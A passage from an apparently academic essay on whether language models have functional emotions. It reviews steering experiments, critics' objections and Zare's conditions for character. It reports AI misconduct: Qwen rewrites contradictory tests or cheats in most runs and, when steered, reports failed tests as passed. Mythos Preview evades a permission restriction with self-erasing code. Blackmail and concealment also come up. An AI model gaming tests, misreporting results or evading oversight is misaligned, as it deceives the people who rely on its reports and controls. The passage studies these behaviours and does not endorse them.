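Jeong tested nine small language models. Steering changed the emotional tone of their writing, and a separate emotion classifier detected the expected change in 37 of 40 cases. Anthropic's method of extracting emotion vectors did not transfer directly to these models, since their vectors for opposites such as "happy" and "sad" did not point in opposite directions. Jeong did not test whether steering affected misconduct. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports steering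 experiments on models that process images as well as text. Adding an emotion vector shifted a model's answers towards that emotion, but adding a random vector of the same size did not, so the shifts don't come merely from disturbing the model. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) studies how emotion vectors are arranged in a model without assistant training, and leaves steering for later work.

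Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of conduct in *Breaking Bad*. They had three open models write stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, with no emotional words or cheating in them, and used the difference in the models' activity between the two kinds of story as a vector for "task badness". They then gave one of the models, Qwen, a programming task whose tests contradicted one another. The honest response was to report that the tests were impossible to pass, but Qwen altered them or otherwise cheated in 97% of runs. Subtracting the vector reduced the cheating, as the table below shows. The amounts subtracted are fractions of the overall size of the model's activity, and the last column covers replies to a failed test in runs without cheating.

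| Amount of "task badness" subtracted | Runs in which Qwen cheated | Replies pointing out that the tests conflict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | not given |
| 0.125 | 83% | not given |
| 0.25 | 39% | 99% |
| 0.375 | 10% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 10% |

At 0.25, Qwen still recognized that the tests were impossible but kept trying honest solutions for longer. At 0.5 it never cheated, largely because it could no longer tell that it was failing. In 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported that a test had passed, sometimes just after reading that the test had failed. A care robot in that condition wouldn't try to hide an injury, because it would believe the lift had gone well. When steering improves a model's conduct, researchers therefore need to check that the model still understands its situation, including in the case of the 0% blackmail rate.

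On another task, where Qwen normally cheated in 41% of runs, adding the vector raised the rate to 87%. But the link between task badness and cheating varied between models. In GPT-OSS, the vector was as active in runs that failed honestly as in runs that cheated. Even in Qwen, most runs without cheating at some point reached the activation level at which other runs cheated. Task badness seems to make cheating more likely but not certain, much as pressure does in people.

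### Whether good conduct depends on these states

Steering can show that an emotion-like state is able to change what a model does, but not that the model normally relies on that state.

To see what a model does without nervousness, researchers would have to set its activity along the "nervous" vector to zero. If the model is only slightly nervous, subtracting a large amount of the vector may instead push it into something more like recklessness. Removing a vector can also have a much smaller effect than adding it. Williams describes an experiment by Gilg and colleagues, who found a vector for how much a model preferred one task to another. Adding it could make the model choose a task it would normally avoid, but removing it left the model's ordinary choices almost unchanged.

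A stronger test of whether a model needs functional emotion would be to remove all the emotion vectors at once and see whether it still refused to help with fraud and still judged a nurse more harshly for acting out of anger. If it didn't, that would be evidence that this model depends on emotion-like states to judge or behave well. It wouldn't show that every machine does, because a language model learns about right and wrong from the writing of people who have emotions, while a system like Arkin's governor is built from explicit rules.

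### Emotions or situations

Peiris doubts that the vectors represent emotions. People usually describe someone with no way out as desperate, so a vector drawn from stories about desperation may represent having no way out. If so, the model may cheat because it is continuing the story as people in that position often do, not because of desperation.

Peiris finds support for this in the Mythos Preview system card, where positive emotion vectors made destructive actions more common and negative ones made them less common. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that unpleasant states such as desperation lead to misconduct, unless different emotions have very different effects. A vector for perfectionism, a character trait, also worked much like the one for paranoia, which Peiris counts as an emotion. Peiris thinks both may simply have put the model into a situation that calls for care. In another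 case, the model was trying to prove something unprovable. "Desperate" activation rose while the model was stuck, but "hopeful" and "satisfied" activation rose as it confidently presented a wrong proof.

The false proof is weak evidence, because people are often pleased with mistakes they haven't noticed. Peiris also argues that a truly desperate model ought to write desperately, but people can hide desperation too, as an accountant might by keeping tidy books while stealing to pay a gambling debt.

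The results on task badness support Peiris more. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues built the task badness vector without emotional words, and subtracting it reduced Qwen's cheating more than subtracting the desperation vector did. It mostly made words about trying and being unable more likely, not words about feelings. However, when they split the vector into parts, the part related to mood reduced cheating the most.

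The two explanations may overlap more than they seem to. On appraisal theories, part of being desperate is judging that one has no good options left, so a state that represents having no way out and leads to extreme measures already does some of what desperation does. The disagreement matters most in practice when a model misbehaves without any obvious emotion. According to Peiris, Mythos Preview once got round a restriction on its permissions with code that erased itself afterwards. Anthropic analysed that episode with a different method, which found patterns for concealment and avoiding suspicion, and did not report whether the emotion vectors were active. If they were inactive, a monitor that checked only for desperation would have missed the episode.

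### What emotions do in living things

The psychologists Amit Goldenberg and James Gross accept that a machine could have emotions without a body or any feeling. But they ask that its emotions do what emotions do in people, which is to help interpret a situation and reorganise the response to it. When a person is afraid, her attention narrows, she decides faster, she gets ready to flee and she remembers the threat better. Goldenberg and Gross count these changes as part of the fear, not as consequences of it.

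Some critics accept that Claude interprets situations in something like the way people do, but object that it represents each emotion with a single, consistent vector, whereas human emotions vary. The same event can frighten one person and excite another, and a review of hundreds of brain-imaging studies found no brain region that consistently goes with each emotion. They think the vectors are learned concepts of emotions, not emotions.

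Part of this consistency comes from the method. Averaging over 1,200 stories will produce one vector for fear even if the model represents fear somewhat differently in each story. Variation between people is also a poor comparison for a single model. Still, the objection identifies a real gap, because a model needs a concept of fear to write about a frightened character, and Sofroniew and colleagues derived their vectors from such stories.

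Goldenberg and Gross say the vectors don't reorganise the model's responses, because its attention doesn't narrow, its decisions don't speed up and its motivation doesn't shift. The vectors affect what it writes next, but so does everything else in the text. They add that the model goes through the same fixed sequence of calculations for each word. It does, but in models of this kind the weight given to each earlier word depends on the model's activity, so a vector could still change what the model attends to. Researchers could measure whether it narrows attention as fear does.

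Some other results suggest that these states affect more than word choice. In Mythos Preview, emotion vectors changed how much the model deliberated before it acted, and negative ones made it stop and think. Qwen gave up on honest solutions sooner when task badness was high. In a study by Han and colleagues that Williams discusses, steering a small model towards a state linked to failure made it less confident, more likely to refuse requests and prone to loops of self-doubt. These are changes in how an agent deals with a task, but they don't yet meet Goldenberg and Gross's requirement of a coordinated change in several processes that lasts for a whole episode and then fades.

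### Whose emotion it is

Nurses can tell that a patient is frightened without being frightened themselves. Sofroniew and colleagues found no such clear division in Claude between representing the assistant's emotions and representing other people's. The model distinguishes the current speaker's emotion from the other party's, but it uses the same emotion vectors whether the speaker is the user, the assistant or a character in a story.

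Williams therefore suggests that the vectors may be closer to beliefs about what various characters feel, including a character called Claude. An actor playing a man in pain has to keep track of the man's pain without feeling it. The same vectors were active when the model responded sadly to a user without being asked to and when a user had asked it to play someone sad. Williams accepts that people's brains may also use some of the same mechanisms for their own emotions and other people's, so the overlap doesn't rule out functional emotion.

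Unlike an actor playing a blackmailer, a model with access to a real email account could send a real threat, whether or not it was playing a part. Williams grants that a role-playing model could do plenty of harm, but thinks that whether it is role-playing still matters for predicting when it will do so. If the model is playing a part, changing the part might be the best way to stop it.

Williams also argues that pleasant states make an agent seek more of something and unpleasant ones less. People also try to change the states themselves, for instance by taking a painkiller for a headache, and none of the studies Williams reviews tested for this. Researchers could give a model a command that turned down its own "desperate" vector and see whether it used the command when it was failing. If it did, the vector would look less like a belief about a character. This would still not show that desperation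 felt like anything to the model, and neither Sofroniew and colleagues nor their critics claim that any existing experiment shows that.

### Zare on character

In *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Zare (2026) accepts that language models have a limited kind of functional emotion. Like the Aristotelians who make right feeling part of virtue, Zare is more interested in lasting dispositions, and thinks emotional states form a character only in an agent that meets three conditions.

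The agent must regulate something like a body, so that things can go well or badly for it. A robot's battery would count if running low threatened the robot's ability to function and changed what it did. Telling a language model that its battery is low would not normally be enough, because the message may have no effect on what the model does, or another message may contradict it, whereas a robot can't run on an empty battery. Zare doesn't require a physical body. A program with a limited number of actions might qualify if it really had to stop when they ran out.

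The agent must also have continuity over time. Regret is about something one did oneself, and people become brave by facing frightening things repeatedly. The emotion vectors mostly reflect what matters to the current passage. The model can use earlier parts of a conversation, but Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting activity that amounted to the assistant's mood. If a language model controlled the care robot and its "guilty" vector was active while it apologised to the woman, that activity might be gone by the time it helped the next resident with breakfast. Arkin's guilt variable was much cruder, but it stayed up for the rest of the mission unless an operator lowered it.

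Finally, the agent needs a model of itself that ties its history to values it keeps. Zare cites evidence that the values language models express become less stable as conversations get longer, and that researchers can strengthen or weaken the models' character traits. Zare concludes that such a character is a setting rather than a commitment. The evidence about long conversations supports this better than the evidence that researchers can change traits. Surgery changed EVR from a responsible man into an unreliable one, but that doesn't show he had no character before it.

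A machine could fail all three conditions and still behave well, or judge correctly that the lift was wrong. The conditions matter more for whether it could be kind or answer for what it had done. If it kept nothing of the injury the next day, the daughter would be complaining to something for which the injury had never happened. Meeting the conditions wouldn't make a machine good, though. Zare points out that an agent with lasting dispositions could be reliably cruel or deceitful, and that one with something to lose might put its own survival first. Zare argues for the three conditions but admits to not having shown that they are necessary.

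Engineers could give the care robot a kind of memory by storing a note about the torn tendon and showing it to the model every morning. The robot might then lift the woman more gently, but perhaps only because it had read the note. Zare suggests testing whether an agent's past still affects its responses when nobody supplies the relevant memory. To test this, the engineers would remove the note and see whether the robot was still careful with her shoulder, and with the shoulders of residents it had never hurt.
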